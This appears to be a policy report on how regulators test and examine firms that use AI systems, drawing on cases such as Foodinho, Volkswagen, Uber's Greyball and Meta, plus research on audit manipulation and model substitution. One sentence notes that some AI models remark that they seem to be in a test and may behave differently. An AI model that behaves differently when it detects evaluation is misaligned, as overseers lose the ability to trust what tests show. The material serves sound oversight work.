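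In October 2022 a Foodinho rider died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery. Two days later the company's system sent a message to his account saying that Foodinho had deactivated it for breaking the terms and conditions. Press reports of the message led the Garante to open a new investigation. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), its decision in the case, describes three further inspections, in December 2022, in February and March 2023, and in July 2023.

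Foodinho blamed the message on human error. Inspectors found that an employee had deactivated the account by hand, but the system then sent the message automatically, as it did whenever a rider's status changed. They also obtained an internal message in which a manager told the employee to do "as for the others". The Garante concluded that the way the company had set up the system caused the problem, which affected every rider whose account was deactivated or blocked.

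The inspectors had a company analyst query the platform in front of them rather than relying on figures the company had prepared. The queries showed that Foodinho had deactivated 6,369 Italian accounts in 2022 and blocked 53,861. In its defence, Foodinho relied on an expert report about staff's role in deactivations. It later conceded that the average number of deactivations in the inspection records was higher than the report had assumed, but argued that the conclusion still held.

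Live access sometimes supported the company's account. In July 2023 inspectors noticed a "rating" for each rider in the data that passed between the app and the company's servers. The company's representatives could not explain it at first, but later said it was left over from an old version and that every rider now had the same value, 4.5. The inspectors queried the server to check, and it returned 4.5.

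They also found a table of ratings for Italian riders, calculated from customers' feedback. The company said its system produced these ratings but did not use them in Italy. One query could confirm the value that the server sent to the app, but could not rule out that another part of the system used the table.

Other checks contradicted the company's documents. The company told riders in its privacy notice that it received their location only while they were making deliveries, but the app also tracked them while it was in the background and, until August 2023, even when they had not opened it. Outside researchers had already found, by analysing the app's network traffic, that it shared riders' data with undisclosed third parties. They write in EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* that the investigation confirmed this.

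The Garante fined Foodinho €5 million in November 2024 for violations that affected more than 35,000 riders, according to Eurofound (2024). During the inspections, Foodinho would not say how many people across the group could look up riders in other countries. Its parent company ran the platform, and Foodinho argued that the Garante had no authority over that. Inspectors could expect to hear this argument more often from ordinary deployers that rent their systems from unrelated companies.

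### Re-running a decision

Examiners at the lender that confirms refusals in bulk could use the same methods, but no equivalent of DTC keeps a central record of why lenders refuse people. The examiners would have to check the lender's records against several partial outside sources. A credit bureau records when the lender looked up an applicant's file, the provider may have copies of the requests its system received and the answers it returned, and the applicants have their letters. I would trust the provider least, since it wants to keep the lender as a customer and may itself be at fault.

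Examiners should start from a list of the refusals and approvals that the lender actually sent to people. If they ask the lender for typical files, it will pick ones that make it look good, and a sample from the decision log will miss any case that somebody left out of the log. They can check the length of the list against the credit bureau's count of searches, then draw cases at random on the day the examiners arrive. They should include some approvals, because the refusals won't reveal a clerk who approved a friend's application without checking it.

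For each case, they then

1. find the entry in the decision log and compare its inputs with the applicant's original form
2. load the stored version of the system that the log names, with the cut-off score, settings and written instructions in force that day
3. run it on the inputs as they stood that day, including the credit file the system fetched then, which may have changed since
4. compare the new output with the logged output, and both with the decision and reasons in the applicant's letter
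5. work out how long the reviewer spent on the file.

The lender could supply the wrong version in the second step, by mistake or on purpose. Examiners can rule this out by computing a *hash* of the stored file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) and comparing it with the hash that the provider recorded on the release date.

For the last step, the time a file was open is only an upper limit on the time spent reading it, because a clerk can leave a file open without looking at it. The number of confirmations is harder to dispute. A clerk who confirms 120 refusals in an hour has spent an average of 30 seconds on each, however long the files were open. Examiners can also look for obvious errors in real files, such as a monthly salary in the box for annual income. If clerks confirmed nearly all the refusals that contained such errors, they probably weren't reading the files.

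### Two hundred refusals

Suppose the lender scored 24,000 applications last year and refused 8,000 of them. (All figures in this example are invented.) Examiners draw 200 of the refusals at random. According to the log, the system recommended refusal in all 200 and a clerk agreed each time. When the examiners re-run the cases, the system recommends refusal in 176 and approval in 24.

Random variation could explain the mismatch. A conventional credit score is fixed arithmetic, so the same inputs always give the same result, but if the lender's system includes a language model that reads bank statements, its output may vary. The examiners therefore run each of the 24 cases another 100 times. In 9 of them the recommendation keeps switching, so chance remains a possible explanation. In the other 15 the system recommends approval every time.

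Those 15 could still include a fluke. The examiners drew only from refusals, so they would pick up any applicant whom the system refused on the one unlucky occasion that counted. But 1,500 runs without a single refusal suggest that the chance of one is at most about 3 / 1,500, or 0.2 percent. If the 16,000 approved applications were equally clear-cut, the expected number of flukes would be

16,000 × 0.002 = 32 in 8,000 refusals, or 0.8 in a sample of 200

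so chance might account for one of the 15 mismatches, but not for most of them.

A changed model explains 7 of the cases, all from the same eleven days in March. The provider's release records show that it moved the lender to a new version on 9 March, but the lender's log kept the old version number until the 20th. The new version recommends refusal in all 7 cases, so these applicants received the decision that the running system produced, but the log listed the wrong version. The lender may not have noticed the update.

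In another 3 cases, somebody changed the record. The applicant's income is higher in the lender's log than in the provider's copy of the original request, and the system recommends refusal when it is re-run with the original figure. A clerk may have corrected the income after the applicant sent in a payslip, but the lender should then have reconsidered the application.

A lender that wanted to hide something would probably change the records in the other direction, until the system agreed with the refusal. Its falsified cases would be among the 176 that matched, so the examiners also need to compare the inputs in those cases with the provider's copies or the applicants' forms.

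In the remaining 5 cases, the inputs and the version are right, and the provider's copy shows that the system recommended approval. These are unrecorded overrides, in which something at the lender turned the approval into a refusal that the log attributes to the system. Examiners would have to interview the clerks to find out whether one of them follows an unwritten rule, and ask the engineers whether a second program blocks certain applicants after the first has approved them.

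Five in 200 is 2.5 percent, with a 95 percent range of about 0.8 to 5.7 percent. The lender therefore probably made between 65 and 460 such refusals during the year.

A perfect match between the re-run decisions and the firm's records proves only that the records are accurate. A model that unfairly refuses people from poor districts will refuse them again in the re-run. To detect this unfairness, examiners need to compare outcomes between groups and look for fairer models, as the CFPB's teams did.

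### When examiners cannot re-run a decision

Missing logs are the simplest obstacle. Suppose 40 of the 200 refusals have no log entry, and the examiners find the 5 unrecorded overrides among the other 160. The override rate in the sample could then be anywhere from 2.5 percent, if none of the 40 was an override, to 22.5 percent, if all of them were. The examiners can still prove from the letters that the lender refused these applicants, and when. They can also check whether the gaps cluster around one clerk or one month, which would suggest something other than a technical fault. Where the law requires the lender to keep logs, the missing entries are themselves a violation.

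If the lender rents its model over the internet, the provider may have withdrawn the version that made the decisions. The examiners could run the cases on its successor, but would learn only what the successor does. If the provider kept copies of requests and answers, the examiners can still prove what the system recommended at the time, but they need a new run on the original version to find out what it would have recommended if the applicant had lived elsewhere. The regulator should therefore ask the provider to preserve every version the lender has used when an examination begins. A lender that runs a model on its own computers can keep a copy itself.

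Examiners can't reconstruct some individual decisions because the system can give different outputs for the same input. If it refuses an applicant in 40 of 100 runs, they can't tell whether her logged refusal is genuine. But they can prove that the decision on her loan depended partly on luck, which may be a more serious finding. Storing the system's random settings with each decision helps, but the output of a large hosted model can also depend on the hardware and on what else the provider's computers are processing. An AI agent that searches the web before it decides is even harder to re-run because the pages may have changed, so its log needs to include what it read.

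Finally, privacy law can require a firm to delete records that an examiner will want. In its 2021 order, the Garante Privacy objected to Foodinho keeping riders' routes for ten months, and other data until four years after they stopped working for it. The company later replied, with some justification, that ten months had been too short to deal with requests from public authorities, but by then it was defending a limit of ten years.

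Replacing names with codes solves part of the problem. Examiners can still re-run a coded file if the system didn't use the name, but they can't contact the applicant to see her letter unless somebody keeps the key that links codes to names. Many files also lack the applicant's race. Examiners who want to compare groups may have to estimate it from names and addresses, as researchers did with US tax audits, and a coded file may contain neither.

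A lender could delete most files on schedule and keep a random few percent intact, under restricted access, for several years. Examiners could still measure how often the lender's records were wrong, but they could not establish what had happened to most applicants.

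## When firms recognise that they are being tested

Undercover tests and examinations only work if a firm treats the cases the regulator sees the same way as all its others. Suppose the lender that confirms refusals in bulk has its clerks read every file during the week examiners visit. That week's applicants get a genuine review, but the examiners overestimate how well the lender reviews files during the rest of the year. If the lender instead recognises the regulator's test applications and gives only those to a careful clerk, no customer benefits.

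To catch a lender that improves only for the week of a test, a regulator needs to know how the lender behaved at other times. If the lender singles out test applications instead, the regulator needs to know how it treated real applicants.

### Better behaviour while someone watches

To show that firms behave worse when nobody is watching, researchers need a record of what the firms do at those times. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) points out that such records are rare, because regulators typically observe compliance only during inspections. A bank examiner sees how clerks handle files during the visit but has no independent measure of how they handle them in other weeks. Most of the good evidence therefore comes from outside finance, where satellites, payrolls and death records provide a continuous measure.

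Under the US Clean Air Act, areas with dirty air face costly restrictions. Many monitoring stations measured particles only every sixth day to save money, and the Environmental Protection Agency published the dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared satellite readings from monitored and unmonitored days between 2001 and 2013, and found that particle pollution around the stations was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared when its air had recently been good.

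Little else that affects pollution follows a six-day cycle. The gap also disappeared when a station closed, and Zou found no gap around stations that measured every day. Local governments seem to have contributed. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10 percent more likely on monitoring days to issue a public warning asking residents to pollute less.

The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, later repeated Zou's analysis with data from 2014 to 2020. Its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that pollution around stations on a three-day schedule was about 9 percent higher on days when the stations were off. The result for stations on a six-day schedule was inconclusive, so the new analysis supports Zou's general finding but not the exact figure. The inspectors did not show that anyone had acted deliberately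 at any particular station. The EPA's air office replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses.

Pollution schedules were public, but hospitals improve even when inspectors arrive without warning, since staff can see them once they are in the building. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) covered 1,984 hospitals and patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. It compared patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of the others. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the gap to 0.12 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.01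 to 0.22.

If inspections caused this difference, they prevented about 290 deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted in inspection weeks, though the true number could be anywhere from about 25 to 540. Barnett and colleagues randomly shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, and the real dates showed a larger drop than 99.5 percent of the shuffles. The researchers could not identify what the staff had done differently. Patients stayed as long as usual, and secondary measures such as infections did not change significantly.

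*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) used daily payroll records to show that US nursing homes brought in extra staff of every main type during their annual inspection. The homes also admitted up to 9 percent fewer residents and sent more residents to hospital temporarily, which left more staff for each person who remained. Staffing returned to normal the day after the inspectors left.

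Even so, the inspectors' ratings were useful for comparing homes. Chen and Dillender estimate that staying in a home with an above-average rating reduced a patient's risk of dying within 90 days by about 5 percent. If lenders respond to examiners in the same way, examinations could rank lenders roughly correctly while overstating how well all of them comply. This overstatement is a serious flaw when the law sets a fixed standard that every lender must meet.

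### Showing the inspector something else

US regulators tested emissions from Volkswagen's diesel cars by running them on rollers through a published driving pattern. Volkswagen admitted to the U.S. Department of Justice that its engineers had written software that detected this pattern and turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving the controls did much less, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 of these cars in the United States.

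The tests that exposed this were meant to show European lawmakers that diesels could be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid a team at West Virginia University about $69,000 to test three cars. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team drove the cars around California with portable measuring equipment. In the state regulator's laboratory, the two Volkswagens emitted about half the legal limit or less. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

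The road tests proved that something was wrong, but Volkswagen took another seventeen months to admit what it was. Its employees gave regulators a series of false technical explanations. They also offered a software update as an improvement, but it made the cars better at detecting tests. In March 2015 staff at its subsidiary Audi assured California's regulator that the larger engines did not have the same problem, and the regulator approved those cars the next day, although they had a similar device for detecting tests.

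The deception began to come out after regulators threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told them that the cars controlled emissions differently on the road than in tests. Other employees destroyed documents that they expected to have to preserve.

Isaac's (2017) New York Times investigation, *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide*, revealed that the ride-hailing company used a tool called Greyball to evade officials in cities where its service was banned or disputed. Uber used data about each account to guess whether it belonged to an official trying to catch its drivers. It showed those accounts imaginary cars or none at all, while ordinary passengers got rides. Uber said the tool protected drivers from people who broke its terms of use, including opponents who worked with officials on "stings". Within days of the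 article, it promised to stop using the tool against regulators. The city of Portland, Oregon, later found that Uber had used it to evade 16 officials.

The Portland officials were already making ordinary requests for rides, so changing the requests would not have helped. They needed accounts that Uber could not connect to the city. Volkswagen's software recognised the conditions of the test, whoever was driving, so anyone who took the car on an ordinary road could have measured the difference in emissions.

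Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a public library of the adverts on its platforms, and Japanese officials searched it to see how well the company was dealing with scams. Reuters' *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, published in December 2025, reports from internal documents that staff identified the search terms and celebrity names that people in Japan commonly used to find scam adverts. Staff then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted adverts that looked fraudulent, until they went four days without finding any. According to the documents, the aim was to make such adverts "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta later used the tactic in other countries.

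Meta replied that removing scam adverts is not misleading, because it deletes them from its platforms as well as from the library. It added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50 percent in the past year. The deletions did protect some users. But Meta also argued that fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams on the platform, which is true only if nobody has specially cleaned the results that regulators see. In an invented example, a platform has 10,000 scam adverts and officials' searches find 500 of them. If staff delete those 500, the officials will find none and may conclude that the problem is solved, although 95 percent of the scams are still there.

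### What AI systems change

A firm can often change what an AI system does by editing a setting, whereas a nursing home has to find extra nurses for an inspection. A lender could require clerks to approve each refusal separately, or switch to a more cautious model, and reverse the change when the examiners leave. An AI system can also treat each account differently without any employee's involvement.

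Many firms treat some accounts differently for legitimate reasons, such as blocking fraud, testing prices or releasing a new version to a few users first. Unusual treatment of a test account is therefore not proof of evasion. Some AI models also output remarks that they seem to be in a test, so a model might behave differently even if the deployer did nothing to cause it.

Computer scientists have studied whether a regulator can design questions that a dishonest firm cannot safely answer with lies. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) choose the questions so that all models consistent with the answers have about the same gap in how they treat two groups. The firm can change its model after the audit, but if the new model still has to match the old answers, that gap cannot change much.

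Choosing audit questions carefully works only if the regulator knows what kind of model the firm uses and that kind is fairly simple. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) proves that if a model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing questions beats choosing them at random. Such a model can give the auditor any set of answers and still treat everyone else as before. Many modern AI systems are nearly this flexible.

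In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) suggest that regulators use facts the firm does not have. Suppose a regulator has records of 1,000 past borrowers, half from rich districts and half from poor ones, and has learned from other lenders which borrowers repaid. It submits their applications to a lender's model. (All figures are invented.) If the lender answers honestly, the model approves 300 of the 500 applicants from rich districts and 200 of the 500 from poor ones, and its decisions are correct for 90 percent of all applicants.

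To hide the gap, the lender has to turn 100 refusals in the poor group into approvals. It doesn't know who repaid. If 90 percent of the original refusals were right, about 90 of the 100 changes introduce an error and 10 correct one. The model's accuracy appears to fall by

(90 − 10) / 1,000 = 8 percentage points

from 90 to 82 percent. The margin of error on the accuracy is only about 2 points, so a regulator that expected 90 percent would notice.

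If the regulator had used a public dataset, the lender could have looked up who repaid and reversed its mistaken refusals first, making its model look both fairer and more accurate. Bourrée and colleagues therefore conclude that regulators must not rely on public data.

The lender could still get away with a small lie. If it changed only 20 refusals, the gap would shrink from 20 points to 16 and accuracy would fall by about 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The method therefore limits how much unfairness a firm can hide, but it does not prove that the firm is honest. The regulator also has to know the model's normal accuracy, perhaps from the lender's own test results, and collect new private records once the firm has seen the old ones.

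### Is this the model the firm declared?

A firm might also answer the regulator's questions with a different model from the one it declared. With a conventional credit score, a single result that differs from the declared model's could reveal the switch, but a language model's answers to the same question can vary even when the model hasn't changed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts many times to a service and to a trusted copy of the model, then used a statistical test to check whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same source. With about ten replies per prompt, the test typically had a 77 percent chance of detecting an alteration. When they tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave replies that differed from those of the published model.

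Those 11 services were not necessarily deceiving anyone. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and customers may not notice. But a regulator that had tested only the published model would have overestimated how much it knew about what those customers were using.

A regulator that wants to run this test on a deployer needs a trusted copy of the model, and often only the provider has one. The regulator also needs to give the copy the deployer's written instructions and any documents its chatbot uses, because these affect the replies. Otherwise the test will flag every deployer that has customised its system.

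*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) shows that text-only tests are weak at detecting a provider that substitutes another model for only some requests. If the provider does so for one request in ten, the average difference from the advertised model is a tenth as large as if it did so for all of them, and the tester needs roughly 100 times as many replies to detect it. Access to the probabilities that the model gives each word makes the test stronger, but many services do not reveal them. Even a perfect match would show only which model answered the tester, and other customers might be getting replies from a different one.

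### Unannounced and varied tests

Unannounced inspections mainly help against firms that prepare for an inspection. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, a Finnish study, reports that 16.2 percent of unannounced inspections ended in a poor grade (C), compared with 6.5 percent of announced ones. The differences were largest for problems a manager can fix quickly, such as poor storage hygiene and dirty work clothes. Inspectors may have been more likely to make unannounced visits to establishments they already distrusted, which would exaggerate the effect.

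Surprise inspections don't always work better than announced ones. Dairies did slightly better when the visit was unannounced. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* reports that, in a Danish trial, unannounced hospital inspections were no better at detecting problems. Even with notice, firms cannot quickly hide a fault that they don't know about, such as an undetected bias in a lender's model, or one that would take months to repair.

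An unannounced inspection can also be predictable. US nursing homes do not know the date of their next inspection, but 74 percent of inspections take place 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. Gandhi and colleagues found that homes made less effort just after an inspection, when another was very unlikely, and more as the next one approached. Residents died at higher rates when effort was lower. In their simulation, the threat of inspections saves 886 lives a year, and making the timing unpredictable would save 10 percent more without more inspections. But some homes would go longer without a visit, so the regulator would have on average 2.7 percent less information about nursing homes' quality.

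Regulators can test a public chatbot at random hours throughout the year much more cheaply than they can visit a nursing home at random, because staff don't have to travel. Continuous measurement costs even more than random visits. Zou cites 1993 EPA figures showing that monitoring particles every day cost about $41,000 per station per year, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day.

The EPA instead stopped publishing the schedule in December 2024. But state and local agencies still have it, because they run the stations. They also have an interest in low readings, and Zou's evidence on pollution warnings suggests that some local governments had been responding to the schedule. A regulator that hides its test dates should consider who else knows them.

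Varying a test's content helps against firms that recognise the test. After the Volkswagen discovery, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests designed to find software like Volkswagen's, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. It then tested every 2015 and 2016 diesel model. Carder and colleagues proposed "surprise" driving patterns that regulators would change periodically. Changing a test's questions makes results harder to compare from year to year, so a regulator could keep half the questions and replace the rest. If a firm does much better on the old half, it has probably prepared for those questions.

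The Japanese officials could have varied their search terms, but Meta could see what people searched for in its library. A safer method would be to obtain a full copy of the adverts and search it on the regulator's own computers. Storing and updating so much data is expensive, and the regulator would have to make sure the copy was complete.

### Accounts that look ordinary

With Greyball, Uber looked at the account, so changing the questions would not have helped. Testers need accounts with an ordinary customer's history, which take weeks to build. The regulator has to replace an account once the firm identifies it. It may also have to keep the purchase of the account's phone and payment card separate from its own budget records, with controls to stop staff misusing the arrangement.

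Volunteers who share their existing accounts avoid much of this work, and a firm that wants to treat them differently must first identify which of its many customers are helping the regulator. However, volunteers give up some privacy and may not be typical customers.

If the disguise works, it also prevents temporary good behaviour, since a firm cannot behave better for a test it does not notice. But the regulator cannot tell from the test alone whether the disguise worked, because a good result might come from an honest firm or from one that recognised every tester.

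### Comparing tests with records of real customers

Records of ordinary business can show whether a firm behaves differently when it is tested, because they cover times other than the test and people other than the testers. US nursing homes used to report their staffing for the two weeks before an inspection, and some anticipated the visit and brought in more staff. In 2018 the government began to calculate staffing ratings from daily payroll records instead, according to California Healthline. The new figures were lower. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) attributes this partly to the temporary increase around inspections, which the payroll records show.

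A regulator could do the same with the furniture shop's chatbot. Suppose it mentions refunds in 95 percent of 200 test conversations about faulty sofas, but in 70 percent of 400 logged conversations with real customers. The margin of error on the 25-point difference is about 5 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it could arise because real customers describe their problems less clearly than testers do.

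To check whether the test script's wording explains the gap between the test results and the logged conversations, testers can send the chatbot the opening messages of real customers, with personal details removed. If it now mentions refunds about 70 percent of the time, as it did in the logs, the original script's wording was too easy. If it still mentions them 95 percent of the time, either the chatbot has changed since the logged conversations or it treats test accounts differently. The version history and new conversations with volunteers would help the regulator find out which.

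The comparison depends on complete and genuine logs. Testers can look for their own conversations in the logs, since they know what was said and when. Any missing or altered conversations would cast doubt on the rest, but a firm that had recognised the testers could make sure it logged those conversations correctly. Someone also has to read and grade hundreds of real conversations, some of which will contain private information.

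Regulators can use automatic screening to decide where such detailed work is worthwhile. In one review of air monitoring in the San Francisco Bay Area, the EPA discussed about 20 data points with the local agency. The EPA's Office of Inspector General estimated that the agency would have submitted about 446,000 for fine particles alone. The Office instead compared 877 stations with independent pollution estimates and found 173 where the air was worse on average when the station was off. At 31 of those, the difference was large enough to turn a pass under the legal standard into a fail. Such a gap is a reason to investigate a station, but it does not show that anyone cheated.

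### Duties not to obstruct testing

A law can forbid firms from identifying regulators' test accounts or giving them special treatment. It is much less useful against temporary good behaviour, because no regulator would want to punish clerks for reading files carefully while an examiner is present.

Such a law could be modelled on the rules that Volkswagen broke. In the United States, a car manufacturer has to disclose and justify any part of the design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emissions controls in response. If the adjustment weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, it is an illegal "defeat device". The law could require deployers to list every rule that makes an AI system behave differently for particular accounts, times or places, including fraud checks and price experiments, and to explain each rule's purpose. An examiner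 who found an unlisted rule could then act on the violation without first having to prove why the firm wrote the rule.

Keeping the list up to date would burden firms that change their systems every week, and the regulator would need engineers to check it. The duty might also not cover what Meta did, since the company treated the officials' searches like anyone else's and actually deleted the adverts.

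A dishonest firm can leave its worst rule off the list. Volkswagen falsely certified for years that its cars met emissions standards. Penalties may also be too small to deter firms. In 1974, Volkswagen settled a case about defeat devices for $120,000. In 2017, it agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and pleaded guilty to charges including obstruction of justice, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*.

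A clear duty would help employees most. Several Volkswagen engineers objected to the software in 2006 with their supervisors' support, but the head of engine development decided to keep it. Whistleblower laws often require employees to show a reasonable belief of wrongdoing. An engineer who found a list of suspected test accounts could show this more easily if the law plainly banned firms from keeping such lists.

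## Voluntary cooperation and auditors paid by the firm

A regulator can ask firms for help instead of trying to outwit them. An engineer who knows that a lender's model fails for some applicants would hesitate to become a whistleblower, but may mention the problem in a meeting that the managers have agreed to. However, the regulator then hears mainly from firms that chose to talk, about problems they chose to raise. A *cooperation effect* is a change in what a regulator learns because firms volunteer, confide, prepare or withdraw. It can improve the regulator's knowledge of a few firms while making its picture of the rest less accurate.

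### Why a firm would report itself

Many regulators reduce the penalty for firms that confess. Kaplow and Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, argue that this saves money, because the authorities do not have to find the violators who come forward. Suppose a lender that breaks the rule against automatic refusals faces a fine of £1 million and has a 10 percent chance of being caught. (All figures about this lender are invented.) It will save money by confessing if

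reduced fine < chance of being caught × full fine = 0.10 × £1,000,000 = £100,000

A regulator that reduces the fine to £90,000 for lenders that confess therefore deters the violation almost as well as before, and its inspectors can concentrate on other lenders. But if inspectors catch only 1 percent of violators, the reduced fine has to be below £10,000, so a regulator that rarely inspects has to give up nearly the whole penalty to get a confession.

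The calculation also assumes that the lender knows about its violation. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), a study of self-reporting to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), points out that a firm may have to search systematically to find a problem, and that finding it can make the problem easier for a regulator to detect. For example, a disgruntled employee might pass on the results.

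Suppose our lender has never tested its model for bias. If the model is biased, the regulator has a 2 percent chance of finding out. If the lender has a test report showing the bias, that chance rises to 10 percent. A lender with such a report should confess and pay £90,000, because hiding it would cost £100,000 on average. But a lender that never ran the test expects to lose only £20,000, so if it cares only about fines, it will prefer not to test. The regulator can reduce the fine for confessing to less than £20,000, or it can require the test.

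### What happened when polluters confessed

Under the EPA's Audit Policy, a company that reports its own violation can have certain penalties reduced or waived if it promises to keep policing itself. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. On average, those that joined the scheme later had fewer accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Regulators also inspected them less.

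The average results hid a large difference between facilities with clean records and those with a history of violations. Facilities with clean records improved, and regulators relaxed their scrutiny of them, which Toffel and Short call an "inspection holiday". The study found no such evidence of improvement at facilities with past violations, and regulators did not significantly relax their scrutiny of them. Self-reporting was therefore a useful sign of good conduct mainly at facilities the regulator already had reason to trust.

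In the version published in 2011, Toffel and Short conclude that firms which disclosed violations did improve, and that the lighter treatment seems to have been warranted. But confessing may not have caused the improvement. A new manager who had decided to clean up a factory might have both reported its old violations and fixed its equipment. A regulator can still use confessions to predict which firms will behave well, but it should not expect the same improvement from firms it pressures into confessing.

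Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared the confessions with violations that the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement, and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. Companies were more likely to confess to reporting failures and less likely to confess to illegal emissions. A lender might likewise tell its regulator that it filed a model's documentation late without mentioning that nobody reads the refusals. A regulator that relied on confessions to judge what goes wrong at lenders would think that paperwork was the main problem.

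Firms seem more willing to report their own violations when they fear inspection. Toffel and Short (2007) found that firms were most likely to report themselves when regulators had recently inspected, prosecuted or targeted them. Short's research also suggests that firms keep their promises better when regulators watch them than when regulators merely warn them, according to *Virtue or Else* in Stanford Social Innovation Review. A regulator that replaced inspections with a self-reporting scheme might therefore find that firms stopped reporting.

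### Secrecy in exchange for candour

US bank examiners keep most of what they find secret, as *confidential supervisory information* that even the bank generally may not publish. *Creating Offices of Supervision Policy in State Financial Regulators* (Salas and Berkman-Breen, 2026) explains why this secrecy leads firms to cooperate. When examiners find a violation, they usually tell the firm to change its practice and compensate any customers it harmed, and they rarely impose a fine. The firm goes along because the alternative is a public case that could damage its reputation. Salas used to direct supervision at the CFPB, and both authors now work for an advocacy group that wants more supervision.

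The arrangement can work well when managers have discovered a problem and don't know how to fix it. Suppose the head of compliance at the lender looks at the queue and sees that clerks confirm refusals in bulk. She can tell an examiner the same week without the story reaching the newspapers, and the lender may start reviewing refusals properly within a month. A lawsuit would take years, and the lender's lawyers would probably tell her to say as little as possible.

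The public gives up a lot in return. Applicants may never learn that the lender wrongly refused them, unless the examiners make it contact them. Other lenders that rent the same model do not hear about the fault. Researchers cannot measure how often such faults occur, and outsiders cannot judge whether the examiners did their job. Wells Fargo's customers learned of misconduct from newspaper articles, years after examiners had asked the bank about it.

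Regulators can reduce this problem by publishing findings without naming firms. The CFPB did this with its findings on lenders' scoring models. It could probably also have published how many models it tested and how many had each fault without identifying anyone, but in a market with only three or four large lenders, even these numbers might let readers guess which lenders were involved.

A firm that does not expect a public case also has little to gain from the offer of secrecy. Salas and Berkman-Breen describe the CFPB in August 2026 as "barely standing", and say that other federal bank regulators have scaled back supervision and enforcement. State regulators have similar powers to examine firms, but the memo reports that lenders without a bank licence can go years without an examination.

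Even where the threat is real, examiners can come to depend on a firm's goodwill. An examiner who will soon need the bank's analysts to run a complicated query has a reason not to embarrass the analysts' boss. The regulator can reduce this dependence by rotating examiners and by obtaining some evidence from sources the bank does not control, such as its customers and its AI provider.

### Volunteers in the UK

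British regulators have relied heavily on cooperation to learn about AI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, carried out consensual audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. It made almost 300 recommendations in its November 2024 report, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred applicants' gender or ethnicity, sometimes from their names.

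The ICO might have learned much less from a hostile investigation, since the companies could have disputed every request. But the results are weak evidence about suppliers that did not take part. Suppliers with worse tools may have been more reluctant to agree to an audit, or may have been too small for the ICO to approach. The audits also covered the providers of the tools, so they could not show how employers used them, such as whether an employer never used the filter or applied it to every vacancy.

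Suppose that 20 of 100 suppliers volunteer for an audit, and 6 of those 20 have a serious fault. The regulator then knows that at least 6 percent of all suppliers have the fault, but the figure could be as high as 86 percent because the other 80 are unaudited. It could narrow the range by choosing 20 of those 80 at random and auditing them with or without their agreement, which the ICO has legal powers to do. If 10 of them have the fault, the best estimate for the 80 is 40, which makes the total about 46. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it is far better than assuming that the other suppliers resemble the volunteers.

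Compulsory audits of firms that declined to volunteer might look like punishment. The regulator can avoid this impression by announcing the random draw in advance and offering volunteers something in return, such as advice or more time to fix problems.

In the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme, which began in 2025, financial firms apply to try out AI systems in real conditions with the regulator's support. The FCA can see how a system behaves with real customers and discuss problems with the engineers before many people are affected. But each firm chooses which system to enter, and will probably pick one it is proud of and assign good staff to it. The scheme therefore can't show how the firm runs an older system that nobody has looked at for two years, let alone how firms that never applied run theirs. The FCA can still learn from the scheme what to look for when it examines those systems. If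 several participants find that their chatbots give worse answers to customers who write poor English, for example, examiners can test for this elsewhere.

Regulators have found it harder to get some newer companies to cooperate. In a joint letter in November 2026, four UK regulators said that some makers of personal AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, had not engaged with them early. This is not evidence that the companies broke the law, since a small company may not know that regulators want to talk to it, and a foreign one may not think that British rules apply. The regulators could start by sending them a short list of compulsory questions. Companies that answer promptly may only have been badly informed, but a refusal would give the regulators a better reason to investigate.

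### Auditors and the people who pay them

A regulator without enough inspectors can make firms hire outside auditors. The auditors may know more about the technology than officials do, but they want the firm to hire them again.

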